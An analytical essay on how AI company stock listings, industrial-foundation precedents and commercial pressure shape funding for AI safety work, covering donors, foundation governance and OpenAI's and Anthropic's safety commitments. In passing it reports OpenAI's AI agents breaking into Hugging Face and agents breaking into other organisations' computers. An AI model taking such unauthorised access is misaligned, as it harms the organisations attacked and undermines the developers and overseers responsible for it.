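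| Grants per year | $720,000 | $180,000 |
| For the testing laboratory | $180,000 | $45,000 |

Maya has given away $1.8 million of her own wealth, and charity has four times that amount. But the laboratory gets $180,000 in the first year, enough for perhaps one researcher. If she delayed her recommendations until 2035, the laboratory would get nothing before then. If the share price halved before the fund sold, every dollar figure in the table would halve.

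### Investors who fund safety work

Jaan Tallinn, who makes some of his grants through the S-process, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without his investment; that being richer lets him give more; and that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well.

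Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn accepts this as fair criticism. They disagree largely about what Tallinn's money changed. If other investors would have supplied the same amount on the same terms, his investment only moved some of the profit to a donor who cares about safety. If his name helped Anthropic recruit, the investment may also have sped up the technology whose risks he pays others to reduce, which Tallinn thinks is plausible but unclear.

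Tallinn's policy also depends on being able to sell his shares. He has said that the difficulty of doing so is a big constraint on his giving, and that his approach doesn't work too well if very powerful AI arrives very soon. The listing should remove much of that constraint in 2027, six years after Anthropic was founded. That is rather late if the next few years are critical for safety research.

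### Coefficient Giving and the $40 billion estimate

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It researches causes, recommends grants and now also advises other donors. Berger (2026) says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from other donors. Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

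Global health and farm animal welfare receive much of this money, but Coefficient Giving is also one of the main funders of AI safety. In November 2025 it gave Redwood Research $36 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its applicants in that year's round.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects far more money to follow, around $40 billion a year, he said in an interview for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He based this on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, they will give away $37 billion annually.

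The model had both companies listing in 2026. Anthropic listed on 19 November, but OpenAI has not. The $370 billion figure looks reasonable, at least on paper. At the 23 November share price, Anthropic's fund, staff pledges and match were worth about $144 billion and the founders' pledges about $119 billion, which already makes $263 billion. The seven founders can withdraw their pledges, which are nearly half of that total.

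The assumption about spending is much weaker. Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, predicts in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that payout rates will end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling", because it expects rich people in AI to behave much like rich people before them. The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants for 2026 were only 0.6% of its assets.

Berger's $40 billion is also for every cause. The next table shows what AI safety would receive from $370 billion under different assumptions.

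| Share of assets spent each year | 5% of grants go to safety | 20% of grants go to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.9 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 5% | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |

Even the lowest figure, about $185 million a year, would be a lot for this field, and the highest is probably more than the field could use well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it, and asks whether there are enough capable people to run the organisations it would fund.

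Staff also won't necessarily fund safety work. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement also supports global health and animal welfare. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign against factory farming that raised $2.3 million and was promoted partly through dinners at AI companies. Donors claimed its first $250,000 in matching money in less than two days.

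### Many donors or one foundation

That campaign also shows how fast individuals can move once they have cash. They don't need a board meeting, whereas the OpenAI Foundation took about eight months after receiving its shares to get its first AI resilience grants close to approval. But a person with a full-time job at Anthropic has little time to assess a $5 million research proposal, and may leave the money in a donor-advised fund for years. Individuals are probably faster with small grants, but for large ones they will need an adviser, and their speed will depend on how fast the adviser works.

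A research idea that a foundation's board considers hopeless might also find a funder among a thousand separate donors. That is less likely if the donors all get their advice from the same place. Anthropic's employees read similar things and know many of the same people, and Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of the company's executives. If most of these donors follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, its staff will have nearly as much influence over safety research as a foundation's board would.

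The foundation is more accountable than Anthropic's donors, though the public can't vote out either. It lists its grants in a public tax return, so people can see what it has done as a whole, and two attorneys general can question its directors. A charity that runs donor-advised funds also lists its grants, but it doesn't have to say which donor recommended which one. An Anthropic founder who quietly dropped the pledge would break no law.

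Anthropic's donors all own the same stock, so their giving depends on a single share price however many of them there are. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. That drop cut TechCrunch's estimate for the fund, staff pledges and match from $156 billion to $144 billion, so each dollar of the share price is worth about $1.6 billion to charity. Donors can reduce this risk by selling once the selling limits end, and a donor-advised fund can hold the proceeds in safer assets. The OpenAI Foundation can also sell, but a thousand people selling at different times would disturb the market less than one controlling shareholder would.

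### Whether these donors will fund Anthropic's critics

People who owe their wealth to an AI developer may not want to pay for work that damages it. For example, an employee who thinks Anthropic is the most careful developer may sincerely believe its critics are mistaken, and would lose friends as well as money by funding them. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

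Stan discusses the example of Redwood Research. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the break-in. Berger says this kind of safety infrastructure would not exist without philanthropy. The case is good evidence that money from AI investors can pay for competent outside investigators, but poor evidence that those investors will fund Anthropic's critics, because the company under investigation was Anthropic's main competitor.

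Anthropic's own giving is also inconclusive. In 2026 it donated $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The donation carries some weight because new rules would bind Anthropic. But they would also bind its rivals, and a company that already spends heavily on safety might welcome that.

Tallinn's record is the best evidence against the criticism, because it shows that at least one investor will support people who want to stop the company he part-owns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations to him included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. A halt would presumably destroy much of the value of his Anthropic shares.

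But Tallinn was funding AI safety long before Anthropic existed, and he doesn't work there, so it would be risky to assume that thousands of employees will act as he does. A better test will come after the selling limits end in 2027, when a group that has attacked Anthropic by name, perhaps for weakening its promise to pause development, asks those employees for money. Safety groups that expect to criticise Anthropic would be wise to find some donors who own none of its shares.

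## Evidence from foundation-owned companies in other industries

Industrial foundations, which own controlling stakes in companies, are much older than any AI developer. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the brewer Carlsberg for nearly 150 years. Such foundations have been through recessions, takeover bids and falling sales, so their history offers some evidence of how charitable owners behave when business goes badly.

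### How a Danish industrial foundation works

Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that the companies they own account for 5% of Danish employment, about half of research and development, and 70% of stock market value.

Typically, an entrepreneur who wants the company to stay independent permanently gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation. The founder writes a charter that states the foundation's purposes. Most charters combine a business purpose, preserving and developing the company, with a charitable one such as research, education or art. A charter can also oblige the foundation to keep a majority of the company, according to Copenhagen Business School.

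Under Danish law, nobody outside a foundation may own it, and its board must be independent of the founder (Philea, 2020). The board usually chooses its own new members, as the OpenAI Foundation's does. Thomsen reports that companies under self-selecting boards have done no worse financially than companies where outsiders appoint the foundation's directors, although self-selection might be expected to make boards complacent.

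Many foundations keep control of their companies through shares with extra votes. Suppose a brewery has 1,000 shares. The foundation holds 300 A shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 700 B shares with one vote each. The foundation has 3,000 of the 3,700 votes, or 81%, but receives only 30% of the dividends. If the brewery pays out $100 million, the foundation gets $30 million, and the foundation's board decides how much to give away and to whom. If the brewery pays no dividend, the foundation has to use its savings or make fewer grants.

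The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, checks that foundations obey the law and their charters. It can demand information, send in an outside auditor and even replace a board, though it rarely does. It occasionally intervenes over grant policies or directors' pay, but it can't overrule business decisions. A foundation's board needs official approval to change the charter.

This last rule could make a Danish charter a good place for a clause reserving money for safety work, because later directors couldn't remove it by themselves. But the typical charter names much broader purposes and lets the board choose among them.

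### What researchers have found

Economic theory gives reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. No owner profits personally from their success, outsiders cannot take them over when they perform poorly, and the foundation's directors do not answer to shareholders.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) has the most detailed Danish evidence. The researchers compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers adjusted for size and also compared the foundation-owned firms separately with larger firms and with family firms.

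| Foundation-owned firms' result | Against all other firms | Against larger firms | Against family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assets financed by owners instead of lenders | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving each year | Fewer | Fewer | Slightly fewer, on weaker evidence |
| Risk of closure or takeover | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
| Investment score, including research | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |

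The most consistent finding is that foundation-owned companies have low debt, which helps a company survive a bad year and probably protects the foundation's dividends. The evidence on research spending is much weaker. The investment score recorded only whether a firm reported any research costs, not how much it spent, and foundation-owned firms scored lower than other firms of similar size. Their large share of Danish research may mostly reflect their industries, since drug companies spend heavily on research whoever owns them.

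Foundation-owned firms also survive longer. Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of them last more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms.

Part of that gap is misleading because founders often set up a foundation when they retire or die, perhaps 30 years after starting the company. A firm that failed in its fifth year would usually be counted as an ordinary firm, even if its founder would later have set up a foundation. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also looked at firms that had already reached 30. The difference was still large, with 80% of the ordinary firms but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones gone by the age of 60.

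Foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as other companies. Thomsen reviews a study of the 300 largest non-financial Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, which found no significant difference in returns. A later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found that large ones earned more on their assets than other large firms, while small ones earned less than other small firms. Foundation-owned companies also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year compared with 6.7% for other firms. Over twelve years, those rates compound to total growth of about 76% and 118%.

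The results hold up reasonably well outside Denmark. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) studied 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, matching foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry. They found that the foundation-owned companies did at least as well. Several Danish industrial foundations, including the Carlsberg Foundation, paid for the research, and Thomsen also had support from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so confirmation from researchers without such funding would be valuable.

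Bonnie Buchanan and Caglar Kaya examined 411 listed companies between 2003 and 2021 and found that foundation-controlled ones had lower credit risk, paid less interest and accepted fewer conditions on their loans (*How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Banks lose money if they misjudge a borrower, so their willingness to lend cheaply is good evidence that these companies are stable.

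A stock market listing may weaken some of these advantages. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, and they suggest that outside shareholders push for short-term earnings. However, in an earlier study of Danish and Swedish companies, Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that the listed companies outperformed their peers and the unlisted ones underperformed. It is therefore hard to predict from this research how a listing would affect OpenAI.

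None of these studies establishes whether foundation ownership causes the results. A founder who cares about the distant future may run a company cautiously for decades and then choose foundation ownership because it suits the company, in which case the caution came before the foundation. Founders may also be more willing to give a foundation a healthy company than a failing one.

The best way to test whether foundation ownership affects performance is to follow companies that change owners. Thomsen describes a study he wrote with Johan Kuhn, which compared firms before and after they became foundation-owned with similar firms that did not. They found no significant effect on performance. If that is right, foundation ownership neither hurts a company's performance nor fixes a badly run business.

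Much also depends on who sits on the board. In Italy, charitable foundations came to own large stakes in former savings banks, and local politicians dominated many of the foundations' boards. Those banks had more bad loans and lower reserves than other banks.

For safety funding, the bigger gap in this research is that it measures the health of companies, not how well their foundations serve charity. A foundation could own a profitable, durable company and still neglect its charitable purpose. In 1969, the US Congress limited private foundations' holdings in businesses, partly because it thought foundation managers would focus too much on the company and too little on charity. Individual cases are more useful than averages for understanding that danger.

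### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. The company's dividends have helped pay for very large grants, mainly for medical research. The foundation's board decides the grants. According to the foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark*, the board may serve only the objectives in the foundation's articles. Those objectives are still broad enough to leave the board a wide choice of projects.

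In mid-2024 Novo Nordisk was the most valuable company in Europe. Its share price then fell sharply as sales of Wegovy disappointed investors. The company appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, in August 2025, and by October its board openly disagreed with the foundation about the board's membership. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep its members, while the foundation wanted much more extensive changes (Nordic Life Science, *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*).

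The foundation won. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors announced that they would not stand for re-election, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidate for chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chairs the foundation. The four employee-elected directors kept their seats.

This is the clearest recent example of a foundation using the kind of power the OpenAI Foundation has over OpenAI Group. It worked within a month, and it worked partly because different people led the two organisations. At OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

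But the foundation used its power to speed up a commercial recovery. BioSpace reported that the new board would support Doustdar's "massive restructuring plan". A stronger company can pay larger dividends, so the foundation's charitable and commercial interests both favoured a rescue. The episode doesn't show whether the foundation would have acted as firmly to slow down a profitable product for safety reasons.

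Because Sørensen chairs both the foundation and the company, another disagreement between them may also be less likely. Hansmann and Thomsen use the term "managerial distance" for how separate a foundation's leadership is from its company's. More distance makes it easier for a foundation to judge the company critically, and sharing a chair reduces that distance.

### The Wellcome Trust sells its company

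The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, chose to stop depending on one company. Sir Henry Wellcome's will created the trust in 1936, and for the next half century it was the sole owner of his drug company, which was its only asset (The Independent, *Charity and company move along diverging routes*). Whenever the company had a bad year, the trust had no other investments to fund its grants.

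It sold its shares in stages:

1. In the mid-1980s it sold about a fifth of the company on the stock market, which gave it some cash to invest elsewhere.
2. In 1992 the High Court allowed it to reduce its stake from 73.6% to 25%, as reported in The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992). A sale that July raised £2.3 billion.
3. In 1995 it sold most of its remaining shares to Glaxo, a larger drug company, which then took over Wellcome plc.

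The last sale was contentious because Wellcome plc's board opposed Glaxo's bid (Bagley and Khanna, 1995, *The Sale of Wellcome plc (A)*). The trustees had to choose between the managers' wishes and the chance to sell at a good price, and they sold. By the end of March the trust was worth £6.8 billion (Wilkie, 1995, *A Wellcome injection of funds*).

Wellcome says the proceeds gave it financial independence. It later valued its investments at around £38 billion, after years of grantmaking. That growth partly reflects inflation and rising markets, and it doesn't prove that selling the shares was more profitable than keeping them would have been. But trouble at one drug company could no longer force the trust to cut its grants.

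The trust's governing board decides how to spend the money. The trust's charitable purposes limit spending to health and related research, but not to any particular kind of research. Because the trust no longer relies on a drug company for its income, it can more easily fund work that might harm that company.

In return, the trust gave up its influence over how the company developed and tested medicines. That would be a serious loss for an AI developer's foundation, though the OpenAI Foundation could apparently sell its ordinary shares without giving up control.

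### Pennsylvania stops the Hershey Trust

The trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust tried something similar in 2002, but the state stopped them. The trust supports a school for disadvantaged children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, which then had nearly 1,300 pupils. The trust had 77% of the votes and 31% of the common shares in the Hershey chocolate company, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. The trustees wanted to sell so that the school's future would depend less on chocolate.

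According to Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when news of the plan broke in July. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would harm the local community, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, the trustees gave up in September, and the share price fell to $65.

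Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* calls this a novel argument that turned trust law upside down, because the trust's deed puts the children first. If an attorney general can treat any public interest as a charity's purpose, ring-fencing money for a narrow purpose protects it less than the wording suggests.

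To estimate the cost, Klick and Sitkoff compared the movements in Hershey's share price with those investors would have expected given the wider market. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. They put the cost to the trust at about $850 million, close to its 31% share of that loss.

These figures leave out what the town might have lost. A buyer may have been willing to pay more partly because it planned to close factories, and workers would have lost their jobs. But protecting jobs in the town was not the trust's purpose. In 2016, Fortune reported that Hershey shares still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments.

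The trustees decide how to spend the income, but only on one school, which makes this the tightest restriction of the four cases. The restriction held throughout the dispute, but the trustees lost the freedom to protect the school's money from a fall in the price of one stock.

The case shows the risk of relying on attorneys general to protect AI safety money. They have their own priorities, which in California or Delaware might include keeping a large AI company's jobs and tax revenue. A precise promise about safety spending would be harder for them to reinterpret than a general mission.

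### Mozilla depends on Google

The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. Its mission is to keep the internet open and accessible, but most of its income comes from Google, which makes the competing browser Chrome and pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla's royalties, which come mainly from search deals of this kind, were $527.6 million in 2021 and $510.4 million in 2022, according to the Mozilla Foundation's accounts.

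Only a small part of this money reaches the foundation's charitable programmes. Mozilla reports that in 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million in donations and grants. The royalties were less than 4% of the $496 million that Mozilla spent that year. Mozilla pursues most of its mission inside the company by building Firefox, much as an AI developer may do most of its safety work with its own staff.

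The foundation's leaders decide how to spend its share. In 2023 they chose to focus on trustworthy AI, but the money is not reserved for that work, so they can move it to another part of the mission.

Mozilla has known for years that it depends too heavily on Google, and it has tried to earn more from subscriptions and advertising. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) reports that this income fell in 2023, as did royalties. Mozilla still spent $40 million more on software development than in 2022. It could afford to because it had built up net assets of about $1.2 billion by the end of 2022, enough to cover more than two years of spending at the 2023 rate.

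Savings helped Mozilla through a weak year, but they couldn't replace Google's payments indefinitely. A US antitrust case against Google could have led a court to ban such payments. The ban would have been meant to increase competition, but it could have crippled Mozilla, one of Google's few competitors in browsers. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue.

Mozilla's position resembles that of a safety organisation that gets most of its budget from an AI developer. Such an organisation has a financial reason to hope that the developer keeps its market power, even when that is bad for the public.

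### Profitable companies and grants that rarely threaten them

Most of the companies in this research were mature and profitable. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash flow. OpenAI can't do this yet, because it makes heavy losses and relies on investors' money to build data centres. A Danish brewer can refuse an investor who wants to weaken the foundation's control, but OpenAI might have to give up its expansion plans to do the same.

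Industrial foundations also rarely have to choose between the company and their mission, because preserving the company is usually part of the mission. OpenAI's Charter could require OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. A Danish foundation's success at keeping a company in business for 60 years is weak evidence that another foundation would let its company fall behind to benefit the public.

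Grants for schools, art collections and medical research also seldom threaten the sales of the company that funds them, whereas AI safety grants may pay for scrutiny of the company's main product. Drug companies face similar scrutiny, but mostly from regulators, who require them to test a medicine before selling it, so the public doesn't have to rely on the Novo Nordisk Foundation to pay for an investigation of Wegovy.

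A closer comparison would be a foundation that funded independent research into its own company's best-selling product and continued the funding after the results hurt sales. The record of these four charities contains no such case.

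## Commercial pressure on safety spending

OpenAI and Anthropic have already had to choose between what is good for the business and what they promised to do for the public, a choice that Danish industrial foundations mostly avoid. Investors, managers and employees rarely ask an AI developer outright to spend less on safety. They want faster products, better terms or a higher share price, and safety work competes with those aims for money, chips and time.

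The pressure reaches safety budgets in at least four ways:

- Computing power. Safety researchers need the same chips as the teams that build and sell models.
- Investors' conditions. A company that loses money needs new investment, and investors can ask for changes in return.
- Staff shares. Employees who own shares lose money if a decision made for safety reasons lowers the price.
- The foundation's own wealth. At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the OpenAI Foundation up to about $28 billion, more than its whole $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience.

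The foundation's directors are not publicly known to have had to choose between the share price and a safety grant. The evidence of commercial pressure so far concerns chips, investors and staff.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team therefore needed chips even more than most safety researchers do. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

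OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date" in July 2023, which is less than it sounds because later purchases didn't count. Suppose the chips it had secured by then could do 100 units of work a year, or 400 over four years. A fifth of that is 80 units. If later purchases raised the company's total for the period to 4,000 units, the promised 80 would be only 2% of it.

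The schedule was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The table applies three possible readings to the same hypothetical chips and shows how much computing the team should have received after ten months, roughly how long it existed.

| Reading of the promise | Units per year | Units due after ten months |
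|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 16.7 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 4.2 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1 at first | 0.8 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and still been on schedule.

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20%. It received far less in the company's regular computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

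His sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. But Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If that person is right, the shortage was due more to ordinary competition for chips than to the fight over Altman.

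Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other jobs in the company. The team had published one notable result, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. Two years later, Sutskever testified that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports.

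OpenAI could argue that it promised the computing power to a problem that it expected many teams to work on. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rely heavily on rigorous testing of its models. If that testing counts toward the promise, OpenAI might still keep it before the four years end in July 2027. But a company has to do much of that testing anyway to release a product, whereas Superalignment's research was meant for systems that didn't exist yet, so no product depended on it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it is keeping the promise.

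Safety work at OpenAI was short of time and staff as well as computing power. According to Fortune (2024), staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, and about half of the company's safety-focused employees had left by August 2024. The field as a whole lost less than OpenAI did, since some of those who left continued similar work elsewhere. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

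### Altman's dismissal and the staff share sale

The nonprofit's strongest power over the company was its board's ability to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and nobody voted against. They relied partly on a report by Sutskever, one of the four, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment bad for developing AGI safely. Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that there was no single cause for the dismissal, and mentioned concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

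A board that can't enforce its choice of chief executive will probably struggle to make him fund research he considers a low priority, so this dispute is relevant even though it wasn't about a safety budget.

The dismissal came at a bad time for employees who wanted to sell shares. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion but had not yet sent the money, according to Fortune (2023). *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reports that the sale covered up to $1 billion of stock and perhaps more. Divided equally among OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although former employees and other investors could sell too. By the day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to take part expected the sale to collapse or bring in less money,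 The Information reported.

Employees could hope to save the sale by getting Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, strengthened their threat to resign by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left OpenAI. The day after the dismissal, he had lawyers draw up papers for a new company for them, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports.

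More than 700 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus for us". In the veto model, the offer gave the board a worse fallback. If the directors held firm, OpenAI might lose its researchers and other staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, rather than continue under a new chief executive.

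Sutskever changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Altman returned after five days, and the share sale was back on track.

It is hard to say how much of the revolt was about money. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* cites a Business Insider report in which one employee said Altman was not the best chief executive, but "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". That employee was anonymous, and others may have admired Altman or been angry about a decision that the board had barely explained. Even Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer about it. But loyalty and money favoured the same outcome, which made the revolt very hard to resist. A future board that acts against the share price should expect something similar, especially because employees now own shares worth far more.

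The revolt also changed who sat on the board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. He had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think the challenge was safety. Bret Taylor, who became chair, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, but Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, still had a say in who joined it.

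The main consequence for the Superalignment team was the loss of Sutskever, who never came back to work after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to get it computing power.

The risk of losing shares could also keep former employees quiet. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused or broke it could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this in 2024, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit papers. Until then, someone who quit because safety research was short of money had a strong financial reason not to say so publicly.

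### What SoftBank and Microsoft asked for

In April 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, with part of that sum depending on OpenAI restructuring. A quarter of the investment would have covered nearly half of OpenAI's operating loss that year. OpenAI's board could have refused, but it would then have had to find another investor or buy less computing power. OpenAI completed the recapitalization six months later and removed the caps on investors' returns.

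The attorneys general of Delaware and California could take OpenAI to court, so investors did not get everything they might have wanted. People who cared mainly about safety grants had no money to withhold and, in most cases, no right to sue.

At the Musk trial, Altman defended OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He is probably right that donations could not have paid for OpenAI's data centres. Even Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity, though he objected that it had overshadowed the nonprofit's mission, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But as long as each new model costs more than the last, the company will need more money, and Altman's argument can justify another concession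 to whoever provides it.

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three rounds between 2019 and 2023. In return, according to Piedmont Exedra, it got an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 employees at OpenAI, and a role in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to anything OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, but the 2025 restructuring added those rights.

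The trial also revealed unpublished terms of OpenAI's old profit caps. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it in full, Luciano-Adams reports. The first increase would have been about $18 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to earn $275 billion to pay everyone's target return, close to Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion. The nonprofit's target, separate from its residual claim, was $6.08 billion, or 2.2% of the total.

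These terms make it more likely that critics overvalued the claim the nonprofit gave up in 2025. But the nonprofit's board was in charge when OpenAI accepted them, and by the time of the recapitalization, investors' earlier conditions had already left the nonprofit with less to bargain with.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough, whatever its competitors did. It no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its rivals.

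Anthropic's old promise to wait for safeguards before releasing a model gave it a financial reason to pay for safety work early. Suppose a new model needs safeguards that cost $200 million, and each month of delay costs $500 million in lost sales. A company that must wait for the safeguards will pay for them well in advance. If it may release the model anyway when a rival is close, it saves money by starting late, and a close rival also makes managers want to hurry.

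The change may still be right. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may take the lead, which could leave the public worse off. Anthropic would also lose revenue that pays for its safety research. This defence is plausible, but the change makes the promise weakest when competition is strong, and competition is the most likely reason for a developer to neglect safety. A commitment to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety would have been easier to keep, because the company could have kept competing.

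No investor is publicly known to have demanded the change. Competition can evidently weaken a company's promise even when its leaders are fairly well protected from outside shareholders.

### Increases after incidents, and budgets nobody can see

Commercial pressure can favour safety too. A company whose AI agents break into other organisations' computers may lose customers and prompt regulation. For example, OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its training pause in August 2026. Dario Amodei spoke of a similar shift on the day Anthropic listed its shares.

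Neither company gave a staff number or a date that outsiders could check, so the public can't tell how many people moved or whether they stayed. Such increases probably fade unless somebody writes them into a budget, because the next deadline arrives as memories of the accident weaken.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its total safety spending, or to report regularly how many people do this work and how much computing power they use. Even a published total could hide shifts from one kind of safety work to another. Suppose a company has 100 people who test models before release and 20 who study long-term risks. If it moves ten of the 20 to testing, its safety staff is still 120, but long-term research has lost half its people. The most useful disclosure would report these two kinds of work separately, including the computing power used for each.

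### Three funding rules in two very different years

A fixed rule could protect safety spending from decisions made under pressure, though its effectiveness depends largely on what it measures. In a hypothetical example, a foundation owns 26% of the shares in Rowan, an AI developer. In year A, investors are excited about Rowan, which has revenue of $50 billion, loses $10 billion and is worth $800 billion. In year B, revenue grows to $60 billion and Rowan makes a profit of $6 billion, but investors had hoped for more and its value halves to $400 billion.

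| Rule for safety spending | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10% of profit | $0 | $0.6 billion |
| 1% of the foundation's stake | $2.08 billion | $1.04 billion |

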